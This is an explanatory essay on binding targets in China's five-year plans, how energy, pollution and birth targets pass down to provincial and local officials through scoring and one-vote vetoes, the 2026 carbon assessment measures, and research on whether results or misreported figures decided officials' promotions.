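# Binding targets and cadre evaluation in China's five-year plans, and what they imply for AI safety targets

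## Five-year plans, binding targets and the officials who carry them out

In a five-year plan, China's leaders set out what the government intends to do over the next five years and what they want from everyone else. The first plan began in 1953, and the current one, the 15th, covers 2026 to 2030. Each recent plan includes a short table of numerical indicators, and since 2006 the planners have marked some of these as binding. Governments must meet binding targets. Each level of government divides them among the levels below, and the officials in charge answer for the results in assessments that affect their careers. China has used this arrangement to reduce pollution and energy use per unit of economic output, and closely related ones to limit births and workplace deaths. Whether it could also hold officials to AI safety targets depends a good deal on how it has worked in those older fields.

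### From output quotas to indicators

The early plans belonged to a command economy, in which planners decided what factories would produce and who would receive it. According to Brødsgaard (2011), in *A Note on China's 12th Five-Year Plan*, only the Great Leap Forward of 1958-1960, a mass campaign for rapid industrialisation, interrupted the planning. *The Return of Planning in China*, by the economist Barry Naughton (2013), describes how the command economy ended in stages, the decisive one in 1993. Naughton borrows a distinction from the Chinese economist Wu Jinglian between plans that allocate resources, which cannot coexist with a market, and plans that coordinate policies to achieve some outcome, which can.

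The second kind of planning grew as the first died out. *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012*, by Sebastian Heilmann and Oliver Melton, describes how planners added local experiments, mid-course evaluations and regular reviews by the top leadership, and argues that plans remain central to nearly every field of Chinese policy. The drafters of the 11th plan also changed the term, calling the previous plan a *jihua*, the old word for a plan, and their own a *guihua*, which is closer to "programme".

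Writing a five-year plan takes more than two years. Brødsgaard traces the 12th plan (2011-2015) from the second half of 2008, when work began with a review of progress on the 11th. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, picked 20 policy areas and gathered thousands of experts, scholars and entrepreneurs to write reports on them. In February 2010 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, discussed the resulting concept and put Li Keqiang, then executive vice premier, in charge of a drafting group. The Party's Central Committee approved a proposal for the plan that October. More consultation followed, a committee of 37 experts reviewed the draft, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approved the plan in March 2011.

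So the Party has already settled the substance by the time the legislature votes. The state broadcaster CGTN reported that the congress approved the 15th plan on 12 March 2026. In *Q&A*, a guide to the plan's climate content for the news site Carbon Brief, Patel (2026) compared the draft of 5 March with the final version and found no significant differences. One of the few additions was a mention of geothermal energy.

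### Two kinds of target

The 11th plan (2006-2010), *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十一个五年规划纲要* (2006), introduced the division into two kinds of target and defined both in a box beside the indicator table. An anticipatory target (*yuqixing zhibiao*) is a result the state expects firms and households to bring about mainly through their own decisions, while the government creates good conditions and steers with policy. A binding target (*yueshuxing zhibiao*) goes further, because it is a requirement that the central government places on local governments and its own departments in public services and other matters of public interest. They must ensure the result by directing public resources and using administrative power.

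English sources translate the same Chinese terms for the two types of target differently. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's bilingual table *十一五”时期人口、资源和环境指标* (2006) uses "obligatory" and "anticipated", while the *Backgrounder* from the USCC, a commission of the US Congress, uses "restricted" and "expected".

The record of the 10th plan (2001-2005), which the drafters printed at the front of the 11th, largely explains why they made the distinction. The economy grew by 9.5% a year, above the target of 7%, but China missed its target of cutting major pollutants by 10%, and research spending reached 1.3% of GDP instead of the planned 1.5%. The drafters listed blind expansion in some industries, excessive use of energy and resources, and worsening pollution among the problems of those years. Officials plainly needed no extra push to pursue growth, but they had faced little pressure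 to protect the environment. The legal scholar Alex Wang (2013) explains in *The Search for Sustainable Legitimacy* that missing an environmental target in earlier plans had few consequences.

The planners made the 11th plan's growth target of 7.5% a year anticipatory, not binding. Eight of the plan's 22 indicators were binding: total population, energy use per unit of GDP, water use per unit of industrial output, farmland, major pollutants, forest cover, urban pension coverage and rural medical insurance. *Energy and CO2 Intensity Reduction Policies in China* (Jin, Kuramochi and Asuka, 2013) counts nine, perhaps because it lists the two measures under "major pollutants" separately. These were sulphur dioxide and chemical oxygen demand (a measure of organic water pollution).

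Naughton asks of a population target, "binding, but upon whom?" The indicator table doesn't specify who is bound or by what means they should comply. In his reading, the target binds local officials, who learn that they will face sanctions if they miss it and then choose how to meet it. He also distinguishes two kinds of promise that the "binding" label covers. China's government had the power and money to build the 36 million affordable homes it promised in the 12th plan, but when a government promises lower energy use, it is promising to make other people change what they do.

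### Energy intensity, with numbers

Energy intensity is energy used divided by economic output. A province that uses energy equivalent to 100 million tonnes of standard coal in a year and produces goods and services worth 1 trillion yuan has an energy intensity of 1 tonne per 10,000 yuan.

The 11th plan called for a cut of about 20% in five years, so the province would have to reach 0.8 tonnes per 10,000 yuan. This requires a cut of about 4.4% a year, the solution to (1 − x)⁵ = 0.8. Cutting 4% a year would leave 0.96⁵, or about 0.815, of the starting figure, because each year's cut applies to a smaller base. At 4.4%, the yearly figures would be 1.00, 0.96, 0.91, 0.87, 0.84 and 0.80.

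The province can meet the target while using more energy. If its economy grows by 7.5% a year, the rate the planners expected for the country, output after five years is 1.44 trillion yuan. At 0.8 tonnes per 10,000 yuan, the province may then burn about 115 million tonnes, 15% more than at the start. The ratio also falls whether factories waste less heat or statisticians record a larger GDP.

Carbon intensity works the same way, with carbon dioxide emissions in place of energy. A province that swaps coal power for wind power lowers its carbon intensity even if it uses as much energy as before.

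### The 20 indicators of the 15th plan

The current plan has 20 main indicators, and again eight are binding. The list appears in *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation by EUCLERA, a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform.

| Binding indicator | 2025 | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|
| Average schooling of the working-age population | 11.3 years | 11.7 years |
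| Cut in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP | 17.7% over 2021-2025 | 17% over 2026-2030 |
| Non-fossil share of energy consumption | 21.7% | 25% |
| Fine particulates (PM2.5) in larger cities | 28 micrograms per cubic metre | below 27 |
| Surface water of Grade III quality or better | 80% | 85% |
| Forest cover | 25.1% (2024) | 25.8% |
| Grain production capacity | 695 million tonnes | about 725 million tonnes |
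| Energy production capacity | 5.13 billion tonnes of standard coal | 5.8 billion tonnes |

The other twelve are anticipatory. They are growth in GDP, labour productivity, research spending and household income; the urban share of the population; high-value patents; the digital economy's share of GDP; unemployment; numbers of doctors and nurses; nursing beds in care homes; nursery enrolment; and life expectancy. All the indicators under the economy and innovation are anticipatory, while all those under the environment and security are binding. Schooling is the only binding indicator under people's wellbeing, and it was anticipatory in 2006. Patel notes that the new plan drops energy intensity as a binding goal and gives carbon intensity the greater weight.

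Even this short table leaves some choices about measurement unstated. The surface-water row starts from 80%, but the plan's opening chapter gives the share of surface water at Grade III or better as above 90%. Both figures can be correct only if they were counted differently, and the translation doesn't explain the difference. An official whose career depends on meeting the surface-water target would want to know which count applies.

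In the closing chapter, on implementation, the drafters write that responsibility for binding indicators "will be effectively broken down and assigned". For anticipatory indicators, they mention only creating favourable policies, institutions and laws.

### The ladder and the Party

Targets are broken down through China's five tiers of government: the centre, provinces, prefecture-level cities, counties and townships. In 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, set up the target responsibility system, which assigns targets to named governments, officials or firms and scores them on the results. Jin and colleagues describe how, under this system, the centre divided the national energy target into provincial ones, and provinces divided theirs among lower governments and energy-intensive firms.

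Lower governments carry out orders from above partly for legal reasons. Jin and colleagues point out that China has no local autonomy law reserving matters for the provinces. Provincial governments work under the unified command of the State Council, and a higher government can reprimand, demote or dismiss the head of a lower government who refuses its orders.

The Party has the stronger hold over officials. It manages the careers of cadres, the officials who staff the state, the Party and state-owned enterprises. Provincial people's congresses formally elect governors, but Party committees nominate the candidates and senior Party officials must approve them. The Party can also move an official sideways, for example from a government post to a seat in a legislature. Wang cites a Party estimate of some 40.5 million cadres in 1998, about 508,000 of them in leading posts. Of those leaders, 92%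 worked at provincial level or below. Beijing cannot monitor half a million people, so the leaders at each level evaluate the leaders one level down, and a good score can bring a bonus or a promotion. In *规划* ("Planning"), the Chinese version of their argument, Heilmann and Melton conclude that planning operates through the administrative hierarchy but that cadre assessment determines how well it works.

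Officials at each level also face targets that are not binding. Growth is an anticipatory target, yet provinces usually set their own growth targets above the national one, and cities often set theirs above the province's. SCCEI's *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a research brief from a Stanford University centre, attributes this to superiors judging local officials partly on whether they meet or beat their growth targets. A mayor with a binding target for clean air must therefore divide limited time and money between that target and growth.

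### What a superior can see

A provincial leader learns about the air and the boilers in forty counties from figures supplied by the officials he is about to judge. If he rewards good figures, those officials have reason to produce them. Cleaning the air is often the easiest way to do that, but sometimes it is easier to improve the figures without cleaning the air.

Economists have a formal account of one half of this problem. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), considered an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure and some of which it cannot. Suppose there are two tasks and only the first shows up in the figures. The best rate of reward for the measured task is then

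α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds to the burden of the other. The denominator accounts for the ordinary cost of paying by results, where σ² is the noise in the measurement and r is the employee's dislike of risk.

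The numerator shrinks as the two tasks compete more for the employee's effort. Suppose C₁₁, C₂₂ and r·σ² are all 1, and the tasks are equally valuable, with B₁ and B₂ also 1. If the tasks do not compete (C₁₂ = 0), the best reward rate is 0.5. If they compete moderately (C₁₂ = 0.5), it drops to about 0.29. If the unmeasured task is also twice as valuable as the measured one, the best rate is zero. Any reward for the first task would then do more harm than good, because it would pull the employee away from the second. The paper's example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores, and who may drop whatever the tests leave out.

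For a local official, the measured task might be reducing energy intensity, and the unmeasured one might be the slow work of moving the local economy towards less wasteful industries. An organisation choosing an indicator has to trade how easily it can observe the indicator against how closely the indicator fits what it wants. Naughton thinks the planners faced this trade-off in 2006. They wanted a more balanced model of growth that relied more on knowledge, but they chose energy intensity because they could monitor it and break it down to single factories.

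The other half of the problem is the measure itself. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. He was writing about the money supply, but Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Before promotions depended on energy intensity, a fall in it was decent evidence of better equipment. Once they do, the fall might also come from a factory that stood idle in December or from a generous estimate of GDP. These last two are usually called gaming, which means improving the measured result without improving what the measure stands for. A county that games its figure passes it to the city, which adds it to others and passes the sum to the province, and officials at each level gain nothing by asking where it came from.

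The case for weak rewards does not justify removing all consequences from targets. It assumes that people will do some work on both tasks without a bonus, as the employee in Holmström and Milgrom's model does. Before 2006, Chinese officials' pollution targets carried few consequences, and pollution did not fall as much as planners had asked.

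## How a national target becomes an official's obligation, and whether it decides promotion

In 2006 China's leaders aimed to cut energy intensity by about 20% by 2010, but energy use grew faster than the economy in the first half of that year, as the State Council admitted in its 2006 decision on energy saving. No province, city or factory was yet responsible for a definite share of the cut. Over the next two years, planners assigned each of them a share and then began evaluating them on whether they had achieved it.

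### Sharing out the 20%

The NDRC divided the cut among 31 provincial-level governments, including four cities. According to Jin and colleagues, a province could propose its own target, and the NDRC accepted any proposal above the national average. If the province proposed less, or nothing, the NDRC negotiated a figure with it. The talks covered the province's level of development, its mix of industries, its total and per-person energy use, and how much of its energy it produced itself. The State Council then approved the result.

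The rule kept provinces from setting their targets too low, but not from setting them too high. Jilin began with a target of 30%, and the coal regions of Shanxi and Inner Mongolia began with 25%. According to Jin and colleagues, the NDRC didn't object because neither it nor the provinces understood what meeting such targets would require. Reviews in 2008 found the targets out of reach, and all three dropped to 22%. So even a binding target could be renegotiated halfway through.

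Twenty of the 31 provinces took the national target of 20%. Four ended up with higher targets and seven with lower ones, down to 12% for Hainan and Tibet. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2011), an American research centre that has worked with Chinese planners on dividing targets, describes the method as rapid assessment and negotiation. The same percentage meant very different work in different places. Beijing had to go from 0.80 tonnes of standard coal per 10,000 yuan of output in 2005 to 0.64, while Ningxia, a poor region in the north-west, had to go from 4.14 tonnes to 3.31. In September 2010 Xie Zhenhua, a deputy head of the NDRC, conceded that the targets may not have taken enough account of local conditions.

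For the 12th plan, the planners added more rounds of negotiation. A province proposed a figure, the NDRC sent back an adjusted one, they repeated the exchange, and a third proposal went to the national legislature. The targets ranged from 10% to 18%. Jin and colleagues cite a comparison of the draft targets with three technical scenarios, which suggested that the targets were a compromise between political bargaining and provincial circumstances. A compromise is probably the best one can expect when the people who know a province's circumstances also want an easy target.

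### Signatures, cities and firms

Once the targets were set, officials signed letters committing to meet them. This was already the practice for pollution. Beijing Review (2008) reported that in 2006 the national environmental agency had signed letters of responsibility with the provincial governments and five power companies, covering sulphur dioxide and chemical oxygen demand. Local governments and the largest energy users signed similar letters for energy.

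Each province then did the same with its cities, and the cities with their counties. Shanghai accepted the national target of a 20% cut, starting from 0.88 tonnes per 10,000 yuan. In their plan for saving energy and cutting emissions, the city's leaders called this target a "rigid indicator" and listed it alongside cuts of 26% in sulphur dioxide and 15% in chemical oxygen demand. An official in the middle of this chain bargains with both the superior who hands down the target and the subordinates who must meet it.

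Factories were at the bottom of the chain. The Top-1000 programme, which the NDRC and other agencies launched in April 2006, covered 998 firms in nine industries that each used more than 180,000 tonnes of standard coal a year. Together they accounted for about a third of China's energy use and almost half of its industrial energy use, and the programme required them to save the equivalent of 100 million tonnes of coal. The state-run firms gave written pledges to the NDRC, and the other firms gave theirs to their provincial governments. The provinces still had to supervise the state-run firms, but Jin and colleagues note that local governments could not obtain energy statistics from large state enterprises outside their control.

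Researchers at the NDRC's own Energy Research Institute (2008) criticized officials for setting each firm's quota in the contracts by its share of energy use, with too little attention to how much it could save. An efficient steel mill and a wasteful one that burned the same amount of coal would get the same quota, although the wasteful mill could meet it far more cheaply. Many firms also filled in their energy reports by hand, and the researchers doubted that anyone could check them.

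Even the word "saving" was slippery. A firm could calculate its saving from the value of its output:

ΔE = Gₜ × (E₀/G₀ − Eₜ/Gₜ),

where E is energy use, G is the value of output, 0 marks the base year and t the current year. Suppose a mill burns 100,000 tonnes of coal to make steel worth 1 billion yuan. Later it burns the same coal to make the same tonnage, but of a better grade worth 1.1 billion yuan. The formula gives a saving of 10,000 tonnes. If the mill calculates from energy used per tonne of steel, it has saved nothing. Both methods had official standing. The better grade of steel is a real gain for the economy, and it lowers national energy intensity, but it is not what most people would call saving coal. The researchers took the programme's 100 million tonnes to mean savings calculated product by product, and they warned that calculations from output value left more to discretion.

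### Forty points for the result, sixty for the effort

The signatures were evidently not enough, because China missed its energy and pollution goals in 2006, the first year of the plan. In early 2007, output was growing by 20.6% a year in six heavy industries that used nearly 70% of all industrial energy. In its 2007 work plan for saving energy and cutting emissions, the State Council listed unclear responsibility among the problems, along with weak policies and investment that had not arrived.

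The legislature responded that year by revising the Energy Conservation Law. Article 6 requires superiors to count energy-saving results when they assess local governments and their leaders (*Energy Conservation Law*, 2007, English translation by China Energy Portal). The State Council also responded, issuing rules in November for yearly checks on the 31 provincial governments and about 1,000 key enterprises. The NDRC ran the assessment of the provinces.

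Each province received a score out of 100, with 40 points for reaching its energy target and 60 for carrying out energy-saving measures. Beating the target earned extra points. The World Bank's *China 40 Year Experience in Energy Efficiency Development*, a history of the country's energy-saving policies, gives this split, as do other accounts. A score of 95 or more counted as "overachieved", 80 to 94 as "achieved", 60 to 80 as "basically achieved" and anything lower as "not achieved". A province that hit its target and earned 45 of the 60 points for measures would score 85, or "achieved".

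There is a case for giving more points for effort than for results, even in a system built around a numerical target. Energy intensity changes with steel prices and cold winters, which a governor does not control. The governor has more control over whether the province closes its worst kilns or inspects its factories. Some of this work also produces results only after several years, when the governor may have left the post, so points for starting it offset the incentive to choose quick fixes.

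The weakness is that assessors often see evidence of effort only on paper. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's score sheet for firms for 2020 again reserves 60 points for measures, and a firm could earn a good part of the marks through paperwork. It earned two points for producing an annual energy-saving plan and two for an internal organisation whose work assessors confirmed from documents and meeting minutes. It earned four for filing its energy report on time and up to four for filing its monthly reports. Investment in saving energy or cutting emissions also earned two points, with no stated minimum. Meeting the year's intensity target earned ten.

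### What the one-vote veto cancels

Because the energy result is worth 40 points and measures are worth 60, a province that got nothing for its result but full marks for measures would have 60 points, just enough for "basically achieved". The one-vote veto prevents this by making failure on one chosen target cancel good marks on all the others.

Officials have used the term for two slightly different things. One is a rule that missing a target means failing the whole assessment. Under the 12th plan, according to Energy Foundation China (2013), a grant-making organisation, a large firm that missed its energy-saving target received the grade "not completed", whatever else it had done. Provinces faced the same rule for carbon intensity in those years. Their carbon-intensity result counted for 50 of the 100 points, with 25 for the year's cut and 25 for cumulative progress since the start of the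 plan. A province that achieved 90% of the year's required cut would earn 22.5 of the 25 points but still fail the whole assessment.

The other rule applies to individual officials. Under the 11th plan's energy veto, as Jin and colleagues describe it, governors, mayors, county heads and their deputies who missed the target could not receive year-end awards or honorary titles, however high their overall scores. The rule also covered heads of the state-run and local government firms in the Top-1000 programme. No one lost their job just for missing the target, but they could lose it for false reporting.

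A province that missed its target faced other penalties besides losing an honorary title. The centre could refuse to approve large energy-hungry projects there and cut its support for infrastructure. Jin and colleagues think these penalties mattered to leaders' careers because they slowed growth, and superiors also judged leaders on growth. The province also had to send the State Council a written report with remedies and a deadline. The results went to the Party's Central Organization Department, which manages the careers of senior officials. Beijing Review adds that the agency in charge of central state-owned enterprises received them too.

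Officials have faced vetoes over other matters, including births and, under "no safety, no promotion" rules, accidental deaths. Each new veto slightly lowers the priority of the existing ones, because officials who must not fail on any of them still have to decide which to address first.

It is also hard to find a province that was penalized under the energy veto at the end of the 12th plan. The official table of energy-saving grades for 2011-2015 lists ten provinces as "overachieved", twenty as "achieved" and Xinjiang as "basically achieved". Tibet is among the twenty, although according to a note under the table, its data were temporarily missing. The absence of failing grades could mean that fear of the veto led every province to comply, or that the assessors were lenient or the figures overstated what provinces had achieved.

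In December 2016 the central authorities introduced a broader assessment of provinces' environmental record. It gave four points each to energy intensity, carbon intensity, farmland, and water use per unit of GDP. Resource indicators were worth 30 points in total, and environmental protection 40. Without a veto, missing one four-point target would have had little effect on a province's total score.

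### The carbon measures of April 2026

The newest scheme, the Measures for Comprehensive Evaluation and Assessment of Carbon Peaking and Carbon Neutrality, drops point scoring. It applies to the provinces from 2026 and is meant to hold them to China's pledges that carbon dioxide emissions will peak before 2030 and reach net zero before 2060. It also moves China towards dual control of carbon, which limits both total emissions and carbon intensity. According to Sinocism's bilingual *Comprehensive Evaluation and Assessment Measures for Carbon Peaking and Carbon Neutrality* (2026), the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, approved the measures on 26 February, and the central offices of the Party and the government issued them on 12 April. Wu Hongjie, a specialist quoted in China Policy's *carbon control indicators to evaluate Party officials*, called such high-level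 handling extremely rare for climate policy.

There are five control indicators, which Xinhua's *China issues assessment measures for carbon peak, neutrality goals* (2026) lists as:

- total carbon emissions
- reduction in carbon intensity
- total coal consumption
- total oil consumption
- the non-fossil share of energy consumption.

Nine supporting indicators cover energy saving, industry, construction, transport, public institutions and carbon trading. China Policy describes two of them: the share of new electricity demand that a province meets with new clean power, and how well it controls emissions from industries in the national carbon market.

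For each indicator, the department in charge decides only whether the province has passed. A province that passes all fourteen is graded "excellent". One that misses a single control indicator, or three supporting ones, is "unqualified", and any result in between is "qualified". Each control indicator carries a one-vote veto, so a province that slightly exceeds its oil limit gets the bottom grade even if it passes everything else, while one that fails badly on two supporting indicators is still "qualified".

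| | Energy assessment of 2007 | Carbon assessment of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a province | The provincial government | The Party committee and the government together |
| Who runs it | NDRC, on the State Council's authority | NDRC and other departments, guided by the Central Organization Department |
| Marking | 40 points for the result, 60 for measures | Pass or fail on 14 indicators |
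| Grades | Four, set by total points | Three, set by the number and type of failures |
| After a failing grade | No honours; possible halt to large energy-hungry projects; report to the State Council | Report to the Party centre and State Council within 30 working days; possible summons |

The change in who is held responsible may matter more than how performance is scored. In a Chinese province the Party secretary outranks the governor, but the 2007 scheme assessed the government, which the governor heads. Article 4 of the 2026 measures makes Party and government jointly responsible. It also applies the principle of "dual responsibility for each post", by which officials answer for carbon goals as well as their ordinary duties. A Party secretary who pushes for a new coal-chemical plant now shares responsibility for the emissions with the governor.

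The Central Organization Department is also involved much earlier. Under the 2007 rules it received the results after the planners had finished, but now it guides the whole assessment while the NDRC carries it out. The NDRC reviews each province's own plan, with yearly and five-year targets, before the central leadership approves it, so there is still room to bargain. The following year the province assesses itself, departments judge their own indicators, and the NDRC arranges spot checks or hires outside verifiers. The NDRC then proposes a grade and consults the Organization Department before the proposal goes to the Party centre and the State Council.

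Once approved, the grades go back to the provinces and to the Party's discipline and state supervision bodies. They serve as an "important reference" when the Party evaluates, appoints and supervises provincial leaders. A province that fails must propose remedies within 30 working days, and its leaders can expect to be summoned if the remedies come late. Serious dereliction can lead to disciplinary action. A province whose officials falsify data badly enough to distort the result is automatically graded "unqualified". The NDRC can make exceptions for natural disasters and other emergencies, case by case.

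In the opening article, the drafters tie the scheme to the "correct view of political performance", the theme of a wider campaign among officials in 2026. *China establishes assessment system for carbon peaking and carbon neutrality targets*, an article from the German-funded project Climate Cooperation China, places the scheme between 2025 rules on officials' environmental responsibility and an environmental assessment of May 2026. The May assessment returns to a 100-point scale and includes public satisfaction as a category, so Chinese policymakers have evidently not settled on one way to score provinces.

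Dong Xiucheng, an economist quoted by China Policy, regards the carbon measures as a move from soft guidance to hard constraint. He also fears that some regions will meet their limits by crude means such as cutting production. Whether the constraint is hard for officials depends on how much weight the Party gives an "important reference" when it fills a post.

### Growth, patrons and rank

Economists and political scientists have mostly used growth figures, which exist for every province and year, to study whether meeting targets decides promotion. In *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted, and less likely to lose office, if their provinces grew faster. Average growth over a leader's whole tenure predicted the outcome better than growth in a single year, which suggests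 the Party looked beyond the latest figure. The study became a standard reference for the idea that China grew because its officials competed for promotion.

Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu disputed this in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012). Using a database of Central Committee members' careers, they estimated what had raised or lowered each member's rank within the Party. They found no evidence that strong growth brought a higher rank at any Party congress since the reforms began. Factional ties to top leaders, education and the revenue that a leader's province collected did help. The two studies measure slightly different things, since a provincial leader can move to a better post without rising in the Central Committee's order. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that growth decides careers at the top.

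In *Political Selection in China* (2015), Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim partly reconciled the explanations of promotion based on performance and on connections. They found that strong growth helped provincial leaders' chances of promotion most when those leaders also had connections to top politicians. They suggest that a capable stranger may become a rival, so it is safer for a patron to promote a capable subordinate who is loyal.

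How much performance counts toward promotion also seems to depend on the level of government. In *Does Performance Matter?* (2018), Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan compared Party secretaries and government heads in provinces, prefectures and counties appointed between 1999 and 2007. They report that economic performance counted for more at the lower levels, even after they allowed for political connections. A county head is no threat to leaders in Beijing, so the Party can safely reward him for competence. If the same holds for binding targets, they should matter more to the promotion of county heads and mayors than to that of the provincial leaders whom the 2026 measures assess directly.

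The growth figures used in these studies may be false. If local officials inflate GDP, a link between reported growth and promotion might show that the Party rewards officials for managing the economy well, or for exaggerating its growth. To tell these apart, a researcher needs two measures of the same performance, one that the official can manipulate and one that he can't.

### The mayors and the birth figures

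*The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) studies the mayors of prefecture-level cities, who had to enforce the one-child policy. Enforcement was one of the main criteria on which superiors judged mayors, along with growth and social stability. Planners set birth targets in the five-year plans and passed them down from the central government to the provinces and then to the prefectures, much as they later did with energy targets. An official quoted in the paper called enforcing the policy the hardest task under heaven. Local birth-planning staff were assaulted, and families faced fines, sterilisation and coerced abortions. A family could lose 10% to 25% of its yearly income for 7 to 14 years for having an extra child.

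Workers in villages, neighbourhoods and factories kept a card on every woman of childbearing age and recorded her births. Their pay did not depend on the totals. The prefecture added up the births and reported the total to the province through the mayor's own office, so the mayor had both a reason and an opportunity to lower it. To check for this, the authorities ran national fertility surveys of 0.1% to 0.2% of the population in 1988, 1992 and 1997. The 1992 survey found that officials had left out 18% of births, and Guangxi's leaders had to write a self-criticism.

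The paper scored each mayor by the gap between the target and the rate of natural increase (births minus deaths per 1,000 people) that the mayor reported. Lowering the reported rate by one per 1,000 raised a mayor's probability of promotion by 13%, about as much as a 10% increase in GDP did. Mayors gained by reporting a rate below the target as well as by reaching it.

The link between reported results and promotion held up when the study tested whether it might exist only because well-connected mayors both report low birth rates and win promotion. The study compared each mayor with himself over time, which removes any fixed advantage, such as talent or a well-placed relative. It controlled for economic output with rail freight and electricity use, which are harder to fake than GDP. It also used the changes in birth targets that came with new five-year plans. These changes move a mayor nearer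 to the target or further from it for reasons unrelated to his connections, provided that nobody sets the targets to suit particular mayors, and the study found no sign of that.

Then they replaced the mayors' reports with a measure from census records. Census-takers work for the statistical authorities and visit households directly, so researchers can use their records to reconstruct how many children were born in each prefecture in earlier years. Mayors could not have altered this measure, and their superiors could not have seen it when deciding promotions. It did not predict promotion at all. They conclude that provinces had, in effect, promoted mayors at random with respect to how well they controlled births.

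### Did the provinces want able mayors?

One could read this as proof that promotion on merit was only ever for show. The authors disagree, and their argument rests on a model. A provincial governor oversees N mayors and wants to maximise

ω·E[Σyᵢ] + (1 − ω)·E[aᵢ | i is promoted].

Here yᵢ is what mayor i achieves, with a higher yᵢ meaning fewer births, and aᵢ is the mayor's ability, which only the mayor knows. The weight ω runs from 0, where the governor cares only about promoting the most able mayor, to 1, where he cares only about total results.

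A mayor's achievement is effort plus luck, yᵢ = eᵢ + εᵢ. The burden of effort is exp(eᵢ)/aᵢ, where aᵢ is the mayor's ability, so each extra unit of effort is harder than the last but easier for more able mayors. The governor can pay a piece rate, a reward for every unit of achievement, or hold a tournament and promote the mayor with the best reported result.

A piece rate is a poor test of ability because raising it doesn't widen the gap in effort between stronger and weaker mayors. Suppose for now that no one lies, and let the rate be w. Each mayor works until the burden of one more unit of effort equals the reward for it, which gives eᵢ = ln(w·aᵢ). If one mayor is twice as able as another, the gap in their effort is ln 2, or about 0.69, at any rate, because a higher rate raises everyone's effort by the same amount. Luck can easily hide a gap of that size. A tournament widens the gap because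 weaker mayors see little chance of winning and ease off. A governor who chooses a tournament therefore learns more about which mayors are able but gets less birth control in total.

If provinces were looking for talent, reported results should have counted for more where they were a better guide to ability, and for less where more mayors were competing for each opening. The paper measured how good a guide the results were by how much birth rates and migration varied within a province, and competition by how long officials stayed in post and how often promotions came up. Both predictions held. The paper also tested whether results merely stood in for political connections, but the data did not match the pattern that would produce.

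In the model, the governor tries to promote talent but ends up choosing at random, because he sees only a mayor's reported result ŷᵢ and never the true result yᵢ. He can audit the report. An audit always exposes a mayor who exaggerates by more than a factor δ, but it exposes smaller exaggerations only with probability p. The governor fires anyone he can prove to be lying. If δ = 1.2 and p = 0.3, a mayor who claims 20% more than he achieved has a 70% chance of not being caught. His rivals face the same odds, so he may lose the promotion if he is honest. When audits are weak, every mayor with a real chance of winning lies. Only the mayors at the bottom tell the truth, because an audit would certainly expose the exaggeration they would need to win.

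The winner's ability then falls somewhere between what perfect information and a lottery would produce, depending on the audits. On this account, the provinces' mistake was to trust their audits too much. They believed the reported figures showed which officials were able, and kept promoting on that basis.

The census measure is the weakest part of the study. Parents who hid a child from the village birth registrar may have hidden it from the census-taker too, and a measure full of errors would fail to predict promotion even if real performance mattered. The paper reports that its results hold up after allowing for measurement error, which helps, though no one can check every hidden birth. The study also covers only one policy at one level of government, so it does not show whether energy or carbon results decide careers.

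The paper's argument implies that mayors as a group would have enforced the one-child policy harder if provinces had cared only about reducing births and had rewarded every mayor for every birth prevented. Because provinces were also looking for talented mayors to promote, weaker mayors gave up, which may have spared some families.

The mayors exaggerated less and put more effort into the policy in years when a fertility survey made detection more likely.

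## What binding targets changed in practice

China's leaders set a goal of cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 10% in both the 10th five-year plan (2001-2005) and the 11th (2006-2010), but only the second goal was binding. Researchers can check the results against sulphur dioxide measurements from a NASA satellite launched in 2004, which provincial officials could not alter.

### The same 10%, twice

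Burning coal in power stations and factories releases sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Schreifels, Fu and Wilson (2012), in *Sulfur dioxide control in China*, report that emissions rose by 28% during the 10th plan and fell by 14% during the 11th. If emissions were 100 in 2000, they were 128 in 2005 and about 110 in 2010. China therefore beat the 11th plan's binding target but still emitted more in 2010 than in 2000. If it had met the 10% reduction target in both plans, emissions would have fallen to 81.

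Emissions peaked in 2005, so measuring the 11th plan's results from that year makes the 14% fall look larger. But emissions would have risen rapidly without intervention, according to *China's 11th Five-Year Plan and the Environment* (2009), an article published while the plan was under way. The 14% fall may therefore understate what the government achieved.

Officials had little to fear from missing the sulphur target in the 10th plan, whereas a one-vote veto backed the target in the 11th. But several other things changed at the same time, and a book chapter, *The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control*, describes many of them.

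| | 10th plan | 11th plan |
|---|---|---|
| National target | 10% cut | 10% cut, binding |
| Reported result | 28% rise | 14% fall |
| Charge per kilogram emitted | 0.42 yuan in 2003, 0.63 in 2004 | 1.26 yuan from 2007 |
| Environmental inspectors | About 50,000 in 2005 | 59,477 in 2008 |
| Who compiled the emissions data | Provincial governments | The environment ministry, from 2008 |

The charge alone could have reduced emissions. Removing a kilogram of sulphur dioxide cost about 1.2 yuan on average, so before 2007 a typical firm saved money by polluting and paying the charge. After 2007 cleaning up was slightly cheaper, regardless of how emissions affected the governor's career. The central government also ordered small, inefficient coal-fired power stations to close.

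Power companies also installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from flue gas. *Effectiveness and cost of air pollution control in China* (Stoerk, 2018) cites evidence that the share of power-station capacity with scrubbers rose from below 10% to more than 20% around the start of the plan. Power stations had already begun switching to coal with about a fifth less sulphur in 2005. But scrubbers are expensive to run, and firms tended to run them consistently only when they thought an inspector might come. A local environmental chief in Chengdu told Stoerk that there were far too many factories for each inspector to catch.

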